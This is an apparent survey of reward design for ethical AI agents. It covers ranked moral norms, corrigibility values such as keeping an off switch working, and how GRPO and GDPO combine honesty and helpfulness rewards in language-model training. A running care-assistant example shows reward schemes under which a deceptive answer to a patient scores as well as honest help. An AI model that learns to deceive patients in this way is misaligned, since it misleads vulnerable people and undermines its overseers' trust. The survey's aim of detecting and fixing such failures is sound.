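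In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push one bystander to his death to stop it. The two norms are to avoid killing anyone by a personal act, such as a push, and to minimise deaths. The formula gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
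|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each column follows its ranking, but in the first one, two lives change the score by only 0.002. Longer chains make this worse. With six norms and β = 0.01, the top norm has about 21 billion times the weight of the bottom one. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven digits, so the bottom norm's contribution to the total would be lost to rounding.

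The benchmark has 98 scenarios of this kind. Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of scenario and chain. An agent trained on a single number, the task reward minus a weighted moral cost, scored highest in all 14, with scores between 0.79 and 0.996. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits the average moral cost, came second in 12. Another constrained method, which adjusts a penalty in the way described above, scored lower in 13 combinations than an agent acting at random.

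This is a good result for a carefully built scalar, but it doesn't fairly compare one number with several. The winning agent's moral cost used the same weights as the test used to grade it. The constrained agents also received all the norms as one combined cost, and Rosen and colleagues did not test a lexicographic learner.

The two best agents did well on the top norms, often by sacrificing lower ones. In chains that included the agent's own safety, they protected humans almost perfectly and let themselves come to harm. The ranking requires some of this harm, because in a few scenarios the agent can protect either itself or other people, but not both.

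The moral penalty can also be the same for different conduct. An agent is penalized the first time it breaks a norm such as "do not push" in an episode, but not for breaking it again. A care assistant with a norm like this would be penalized for its first lie but not for later ones in the same episode. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order also can't represent a tragic dilemma between norms of equal force.

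### Deciding by reasons or moral theories

Dargasz uses a separate reasoning unit, instead of a combined reward, to work out what the agent ought to do. The delivery robot on the bridge has default rules ranked by priority, so a stronger rule overrides a weaker one when they conflict. One rule obliges the robot to rescue anyone who is in the water, and another obliges it not to push anyone off the bridge. The robot then uses a separate component for each obligation, such as a filter that blocks forbidden moves or a network that learns to carry out rescues by reinforcement learning. That network still needs a reward for the rescue task.

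The robot learns its rules from a moral judge's comments on particular cases. If the robot passes a drowning person, the judge points out the reason the robot missed, and the robot adds the rule. In the prototype, the judge was a program, and Dargasz reports that the robot learned to infer its obligations and act on them.

With a rule against misleading patients, the care assistant's filter would remove L and S, and a rule to help would then select M. Anyone checking the assistant could see which rule applied. But the quality of the priorities depends on the judge's moral views. Dargasz describes a robot that learns to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz considers the robot's reasoning arguably sound, but many people would disagree. The rules also respond to facts rather than probabilities, so they don't specify how likely a patient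 must be to misunderstand before a sentence counts as misleading. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the framework.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that evaluates each plan under several moral theories. Each theory can use its own kind of measure, such as a number for well-being or a yes or no for breaking the law. The planner first finds the Pareto-optimal plans, then checks every possible outcome of each one, in hindsight, for objections under each theory. An outcome is open to objection only if another plan turned out better by that theory and was also expected to. The planner adds up the probabilities of each plan's outcomes that are open to objection, theory by theory, and picks the plan with the lowest total. If the theories are ranked, a higher theory can block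 objections based on a lower one.

Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, which would put her at risk. When Hal's and Carla's interests had equal rank, the planner chose theft, with a total of 0.109. When Carla's interests ranked above Hal's, Hal stayed at home. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised the total to 0.237, but theft was still the best plan.

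Suppose the care assistant's designer ranks honesty and helpfulness equally. M is open to an objection based on helpfulness, because L would have helped more, and L is open to one based on honesty. Both objections are certain to apply, so M and L tie again. Ranking honesty above helpfulness blocks the objection to M and breaks the tie. The total also depends on how the designer counts theories, since splitting honesty into two theories that always agree would double honesty's weight.

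Kolker and colleagues exclude plans that randomise, because they consider randomness arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This would rule out a plan that lies to one patient in five at random. Their problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

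### Five ranked safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses ranking to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic setting, the assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its five values, from highest to lowest priority, are:

1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
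3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding actions that change what could be achieved later;
5. doing the task.

Nayebi proves that an agent following any optimal policy in this one-step setting waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents.

Nayebi's combination is a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic and contrasts it with a single reward. If task values lie between −10 and 10 and the smallest impact that counts is 0.1, the weight on avoiding impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. A large penalty has to meet the same kind of threshold. The guarantee comes from limiting the task reward and keeping the gaps between the weights, which are both possible with a single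 reward.

The method tolerates some error. With weights of 600, 500, 400, 300 and 1, the probability of a failure is at most about 0.115 × (planning error + 4 × model error), or about 6 per cent if both errors are 0.1. But the weighted sum can range over about 2,800 units, so a model error of 0.1 is only one part in 28,000 of that range. The bound holds only if the error is that small for every outcome.

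A separate value can also give different moral states the same score. The third value is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise, so ten false statements score the same as one. A true but misleading statement scores the same as a frank one, so the assistant may lose nothing on this value by saying that a sedative "will do you good".

### Whether the collapse has only moved

One objection to all these methods is that the final choice still orders the options. An agent that chooses consistently among finitely many options behaves as if it were maximising one number, whatever it calculates along the way. Several of the methods do compute such a number. Morality Chains and Nayebi's method both end with a weighted sum, and Kolker and colleagues' planner minimises a total. Ghasemi and Crowley, who favour keeping objectives separate, ask whether ethical guidance can avoid being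 reduced to a scalar again, and suggest that if it can't, the limit may lie in standard reinforcement learning. Their proposed design first blocks forbidden actions and then has a router choose between two policies, so the router still needs a rule for choosing between them.

One reply is that some of these rules can't be reduced to maximising an expected scalar, because constraints violate independence and slack can make the choice between two plans depend on a third. But these properties hardly count in the rules' favour, since they also produce the unequal treatment of the anxious patients and the switch to a less honest plan.

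A better reply is that it matters when the collapse happens. The reward h − 3d discards the difference between M and L before training starts, and it can't be recovered from the reward later. An agent with separate rewards still discards the difference, but only when it acts. Until then, an auditor can see that one option involves a lie, and the designer can change the weights without collecting new data.

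Somebody also has to choose the vector's entries. Vamplew and colleagues say that they must cover everything that any affected person considers relevant, and a vector leaves out any consideration that nobody lists, just as a scalar does. But adding entries can also make the Pareto set less selective. If the designer adds one for leaving the patient undisturbed, on which N scores 1 and the others 0, N joins M and L in the set. With enough entries, almost every option is best at something, so the set rules out almost nothing.

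More entries also make agreement harder. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models people and AI systems that exchange messages until their estimates of every objective are within ε of each other. With k objectives and n parties, the worst case requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

k × n² × log(1/ε),

even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Doubling the objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the parties quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should agree on a small set or set priorities. The bound supports the advice better than the conclusion. Going from five objectives to fifty multiplies the minimum by only ten, and it becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is itself enormous, for example one for every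 possible situation. Merging the objectives into one reward wouldn't make the disagreement disappear either, because people would still have to agree on the weights.

The agent can also leave some choices to a person. A vector makes this easier because it shows when the considerations conflict. Suppose again that any deception weight from 4 to 7 is permissible. M is best at every such weight, so the assistant can choose it. If M is unavailable, the choice between N and L depends on the weight. The assistant can then stop and show a nurse both vectors, (0, 0) and (−1, 5). The nurse may choose one of them or think of another option, such as explaining the sedative to the patient.

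Asking is an action too, so the agent still needs a rule for when to ask. Nayebi's assistant always asks, which is safe only if the person considers each request carefully. Nayebi proves that the assistant does no harm on average if the person stops every action that is expected to be worse than stopping, and if shutting down is harmless on average. Without such a person, a fully corrigible assistant can still do more harm than good. Asking only when the permissible weights lead to different choices would give the nurse fewer decisions to make and more time for each, but it works only if somebody has set the range of weights correctly.

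## Training language models without collapsing the rewards again

A designer can keep honesty and help as separate rewards and still lose the distinction during training, because many programs that train language models by reinforcement learning add the rewards together before updating the model. For the care assistant, this gives M (modest honest help) and L (larger help by deceiving) the same score again.

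### Group-relative training

A widely used method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the training program does the following:

1. Sample a group of responses from the current model.
2. Add up each response's rewards, using weights if the designer has set any.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each response's total.
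4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the totals, which measures their spread.

The final number is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the assistant samples N, M, L and S once each, with rewards of −3d for honesty and h for help. The totals are 0, 2, 2 and 0, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so M and L each get an advantage of 0.87, and N and S each get −0.87.

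*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division in step 4 loses further information. Its example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. The two totals can form six combinations, ignoring order. If the totals are equal, both advantages are 0. If they differ, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, however large the difference. The six combinations therefore yield only two sets of advantages, and a response that earns both rewards when the other earns neither gets the same advantage as one that leads by a single reward.

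Liu and colleagues' alternative, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Before that rescaling, a response that leads on both rewards gets 1.41 and one that leads on a single reward gets 0.71, so the method now produces three sets of advantages. Leaving out the division in step 4 would also separate these cases, but a model they trained that way never learned the required output format.

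GDPO doesn't always separate honesty from helpfulness, though. If one response is honest but unhelpful and the other is helpful but dishonest, each gets an advantage of 0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other, which add up to 0 when the rewards have equal weights. The advantages also cancel in an example with three responses, where the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this example, but that is true only of each reward separately.

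### Why summing first is many-to-one

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that adding rewards first loses information even when the rewards can take any value. Take one response with rewards r₁, …, r_K and weights w₁, …, w_K, and hold the other responses in its group fixed. Its total is

s = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K.

The group's average and standard deviation depend only on s and the other totals, which are fixed, so the advantage depends only on s. Any two sets of rewards with the same s therefore get the same advantage, which is why M and L cannot differ.

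If the program normalises each reward first, the advantage becomes

w₁f₁(r₁) + … + w_K f_K(r_K),

where each function f depends on how the other responses scored on that one reward. Two responses with the same s will then usually get different advantages. The proof requires at least three responses, because with two a normalised reward can only be −0.71, 0 or 0.71.

The proof can show only that different sets of rewards usually get different scores, because any continuous score that combines several considerations must give some different sets the same score. Normalising the rewards first changes which sets tie, but some still do.

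### How the other responses change the weights

For the care assistant, normalising first can break the tie between M and L in either direction. The table compares the group N, M, L, S with a group that contains M twice and no N. Honesty and help have equal weights after normalisation, and the table omits the final rescaling because it doesn't affect the order.

| Outcome | N, M, L, S: summed first | N, M, L, S: normalised first | M, M, L, S: summed first | M, M, L, S: normalised first |
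|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | −0.87 | −0.33 | | |
| M | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| L | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| S | −0.87 | −0.63 | −1.50 | −0.87 |

Dividing each reward by its own spread makes the penalty for deception, in units of help, equal to the spread of help divided by the spread of deception. This penalty is 3.6 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. Modest honest help (M) scores higher than the lie (L) only when the penalty is above 3, so it scores higher in the first group and lower in the second. A designer who wants a penalty of 6 would have to multiply the honesty reward by 1.7 in the first group and by 2.4 in the second, so no fixed weight gives that penalty in both.

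*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, GDPO maximises a weighted sum of the rewards in which each weight is divided by that reward's spread on the current prompt. GDPO is still a scalar method, but its weights change from prompt to prompt.

This also limits what one can learn from counting ties. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains models that generate several words at once and rewards them for both correct answers and speed. It defines the collapse ratio as the share of pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. On school maths problems, normalising first substantially lowered the ratio and made training steadier. In the group M, M, L, S, normalising first lowers the ratio from three pairs in six to one in six. The remaining tie, between the two copies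 of M, is harmless, but the deceptive response L now ranks first. A low collapse ratio is therefore a good sign only if someone has also checked how the responses rank.

### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In tool calling, a model had to choose the right software function and write its request in a fixed format. In mathematics, it had to answer correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In coding, the program had to pass its tests within a length limit, and some runs also rewarded code that ran without errors. Some of the results were:

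| Task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME competition maths, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME competition maths, 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
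| CodeContests, two rewards | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| CodeContests, three rewards | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Code with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The gains were uneven, and GRPO was up to 0.9 points more accurate on several of the other maths tests. The two models had scored 29.8 and 55.4 per cent on AIME before this training, so both methods shortened answers but lowered accuracy somewhat.

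Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling and tested it on new prompts. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397), but GRPO was level or slightly ahead with two rewards (0.479 against 0.474) and with four (0.519 against 0.516). Distinguishing more combinations of rewards doesn't reliably produce a better model.

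### Paying one reward only when another is met

Liu and colleagues also tried to make correctness matter more than length. The models learned the easy length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its score before training, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent.

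A designer could give the care assistant a reward of 1 for honesty, and add a reward for help only if the response is honest. N then gets 1, M gets 3, and L and S get 0. Because this reward is a single number, it works with ordinary GRPO, and it ranks the outcomes in the same order as v except for the tie between L and S. The tie is a drawback of the rule, which gives every lie 0, whether it is trivial or dangerous. The rule also does not give honesty strict priority, because the assistant would still prefer the earlier plan, with 5 units of help and a 1 per cent chance of a lie, to M.

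*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, recommends the same kind of rule. It describes four attempts at GDPO variants, none of which beat a single reward whose secondary parts depended on correctness. One variant used five separate rewards, which diluted the correctness signal. This is weak evidence against GDPO in general, because the logs come from one team and one of the attempts ran out of memory.

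### Correlated rewards

Making one reward conditional on another causes them to rise and fall together, so their weights alone don't determine how strongly training favours each one. If accuracy has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.3, and their normalised rewards have a correlation of 0.9, then the combined signal has a covariance of 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 with accuracy and 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.20 with length. Training therefore favours the two almost equally, even though length has less than a third of accuracy's weight.

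Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction called whitening, which removes the overlap between rewards before applying the weights. It can backfire badly. With weights a > b on two rewards, whitening trains the model to lower the second reward whenever their correlation is above

2ab/(a² + b²).

In a maths experiment where the correlation between the two rewards started at about 0.98, the reward for stating the answer in the required form fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The same correction could train an assistant to be less honest if a designer gave help a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0.3, and the correlation between them was above 0.55. With equal weights, this reversal does not occur.

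In tool calling with three or four rewards, whitening gave higher reward than GDPO on the training prompts in all ten paired runs. Its accuracy on new prompts was no better than GDPO's with three rewards and about 0.03 lower with four. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend whitening for improving accuracy.

*SAW* (2026) changes the weights on the rewards during training, because a model may stop improving on one reward while still learning another.

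### Training a separate policy for each reward

The experiments described so far in this section test tool calls, maths, code and answer length, not morality. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, which is closer to morality.

The PRISM method trains one policy for each reward and another that imitates responses that fail on any reward. All the policies share most of one language model. To choose each word, the system takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for each possible next word and subtracts a multiple of the failure policy's score. As with a stored set of policies, the designer can change the weights without retraining.

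The average scores for the 3-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts were:

| Method | Alpaca: useful | Alpaca: harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF: useful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.03 | 3.49 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 | 4.79 | 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 4.86 | 6.36 |

PRISM is slightly ahead, and normalising the rewards separately made almost no difference. The table gives no margins of error, so the smallest gaps may be noise.

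PRISM also doesn't avoid scalars as completely as its title suggests. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the ideal mixed policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards minus a KL penalty and a shared penalty for failing on any of the rewards. If M and L tie on the weighted sum, only the shared penalty can favour one over the other.

### A dementia-care agent

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most like the care assistant. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with simulated dementia patients who were confused or resisted care. After each conversation, a larger language model scored progress on the care task, respect for the patient and the patient's final state. The simulator also tracked the patient's distress and resistance on scales from 0 to 3, which showed whether each turn had reduced them.

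Song and colleagues left safety out of the sum of five ranks that makes up a safe conversation's advantage. If a judge found a serious violation, such as coercing a patient who then became more upset, the whole conversation got a fixed advantage of −λ and no credit for good care. They say that a violation then always scores below every safe conversation in its group. This requires λ to be above 5, because each of the five ranks can be as low as −1. The fixed advantage also discourages violations when every conversation in a group contains one, whereas an ordinary penalty would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

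| Training method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from the veto. The veto alone slightly lowered the quality of care, but the turn-by-turn rewards and a different normalisation method more than made up for this. That method replaces each reward with its rank in the group, which collapses the rewards in a new way. A response that reduces distress by three levels gets the same top rank as one that reduces it by one level in another group.

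All these patients were simulated, and a language model produced the scores in the table, although ten caregivers and experts also preferred the full method's responses to those of the other methods they saw. The veto would not separate M from L either, because the agent's instructions list "therapeutic fibbing" among ten clinical strategies, and lying in itself is not one of the four kinds of violation. A designer who thinks that lying wrongs the patient would need to add it as a fifth kind.

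### How a written rubric becomes one score

Many moral rewards now start as written criteria that a language model applies to each response. Two papers from company labs show how the model's judgments become a number.

Ye and colleagues at Apple had a model break each image caption into short claims. A claim counted as correct only if it was true and a person could point to what it described in the image. The model also rated clarity, fluency and coherence from 1 to 10. Training then normalised the scores for correctness, coverage and language separately and combined them with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The rubric gives some different cases the same mark before the scores are normalised. "A family" may be a reasonable and true description of the people in a photograph, but nobody can point to the relationship, so the claim gets the same mark as one about an object that isn't there. Ye and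 colleagues acknowledge that their reward may undervalue such inferences.

For moral reasoning, the main example is *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark in which experts wrote 23,018 weighted criteria for 1,000 cases. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular person's interests. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of them at Microsoft Research, turned these criteria into a training reward. A judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is

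(positive weight met ÷ total positive weight) − (negative weight met ÷ total negative weight).

Suppose a rubric scores answers to the question of whether the care assistant should pass off a sedative as a vitamin. It gives 3 points for considering the patient's right to know, 3 for considering his need for sleep and 2 for a practical suggestion. An answer that ignores only his right to know gets 5/8, as does one that ignores only his need for sleep. If the only negative criterion is recommending the lie, meeting it lowers the score by 1 whether its weight is 1 or 3, because the formula divides the weight by itself.

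The judge also introduces errors. Zhang and colleagues used a small model to imitate GPT-5's judgments because GPT-5 was too expensive to run throughout training. The two models agreed on 87 per cent of everyday dilemmas, but on only 69 per cent of cases that required reasoning within a particular moral theory.

A rubric also can't reward a consideration that nobody wrote down. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), language models wrote rubrics for 100 MoReBench cases, and the best models captured 89 per cent of the considerations in the human rubrics. That is good enough to help an expert find gaps, but a designer who relied on the models alone could miss about one consideration in nine.

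### Whether moral reasoning needs diverse answers

If several answers to a dilemma are defensible, a method that seeks the highest reward might seem likely to settle on one and lose the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this with FlowRL, which tries to produce each response with a probability that depends only on its reward. They compared it with several methods that maximise reward, including DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The scores for single answers were:

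| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Llama, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO did best throughout, so maximising reward can work well on this benchmark. But FlowRL, the only method of its kind in the study, beat GRPO in every column. The results are therefore better evidence about DAPO than about reward maximisation in general.

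Zhang and colleagues also mapped 500 high-scoring answers per question by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to moral questions clustered more tightly than answers to maths problems. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. All six sampled answers, from three training methods, recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

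This agreement may come from the rubric. An answer scores well by covering the listed considerations, so answers that follow the same template will do well even if other conclusions are defensible. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a second study that made a similar comparison and found similar results, warns that its results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant" and says that the need for diversity depends on the rewards the evaluator produces. Neither study tests whether the evaluator had already given the same reward to answers that should have been distinguished. MoReBench also grades written reasoning, and a model that lists every relevant consideration may still deceive a patient when it acts.

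### A check with matched pairs

A designer can test for collapse directly, with pairs of responses that differ in one moral feature. For the care assistant, one response might be "This is a sedative, and it should help you sleep" and the other "This is a vitamin, and it should help you sleep". The check has five steps:

1. Write perhaps 200 pairs for each feature on the list of moral distinctions, with the same tone, length and amount of help. Have people confirm which response in each pair is better.
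2. Write control pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the patient's name.
3. Score every response with the reward model. Count how often the better one wins, and compare the typical margin with the margin in the control pairs.
4. Place each pair in several real groups of sampled responses and calculate the advantages with the actual training code. Count the ties and the reversals.
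5. Before and after training, measure how likely the model is to produce each response. Also let it answer similar prompts freely, and count how often it lies.

A reward model that chose at random would pick the better response in about 100 of 200 pairs, and would rarely reach 115. Passing that mark is still a low standard, because a model that is right in 130 pairs is sensitive to the feature but scores the worse response higher in more than a third of the pairs.

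The stage at which the distinction disappears suggests what to repair:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model gives both responses about the same score | The rubric or reward model misses the feature | Add a criterion or more examples |
| The scores differ but the advantages tie or reverse | The way training combines the rewards | Make other rewards conditional on this one, or use a veto |
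| The advantages are right but behaviour doesn't change | The model rarely samples one of the responses, or training holds it too close to its starting point | Add such prompts, or weaken the KL penalty |
| Behaviour is good although the rewards tie | Habits from earlier training | Fix the reward before training further |

Step 5 can also show how strongly training favoured one response. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' probabilities should change by the difference in their rewards divided by β, according to the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty of strength β. In the earlier example with β = 1, training on v multiplied M's probability relative to L by about 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which is the difference between their moral values. Real training only approximates the formula, but a change near zero on pairs that people consider important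 is a clear warning.

The model may never phrase a lie the way the designer did in the written pairs, so some pairs should come from the model's own responses, with a person changing only the relevant feature. The designer should also repeat step 4 during training, because the groups the model samples change as the model does, and a pair that had the right order in the first week may have the wrong one later.
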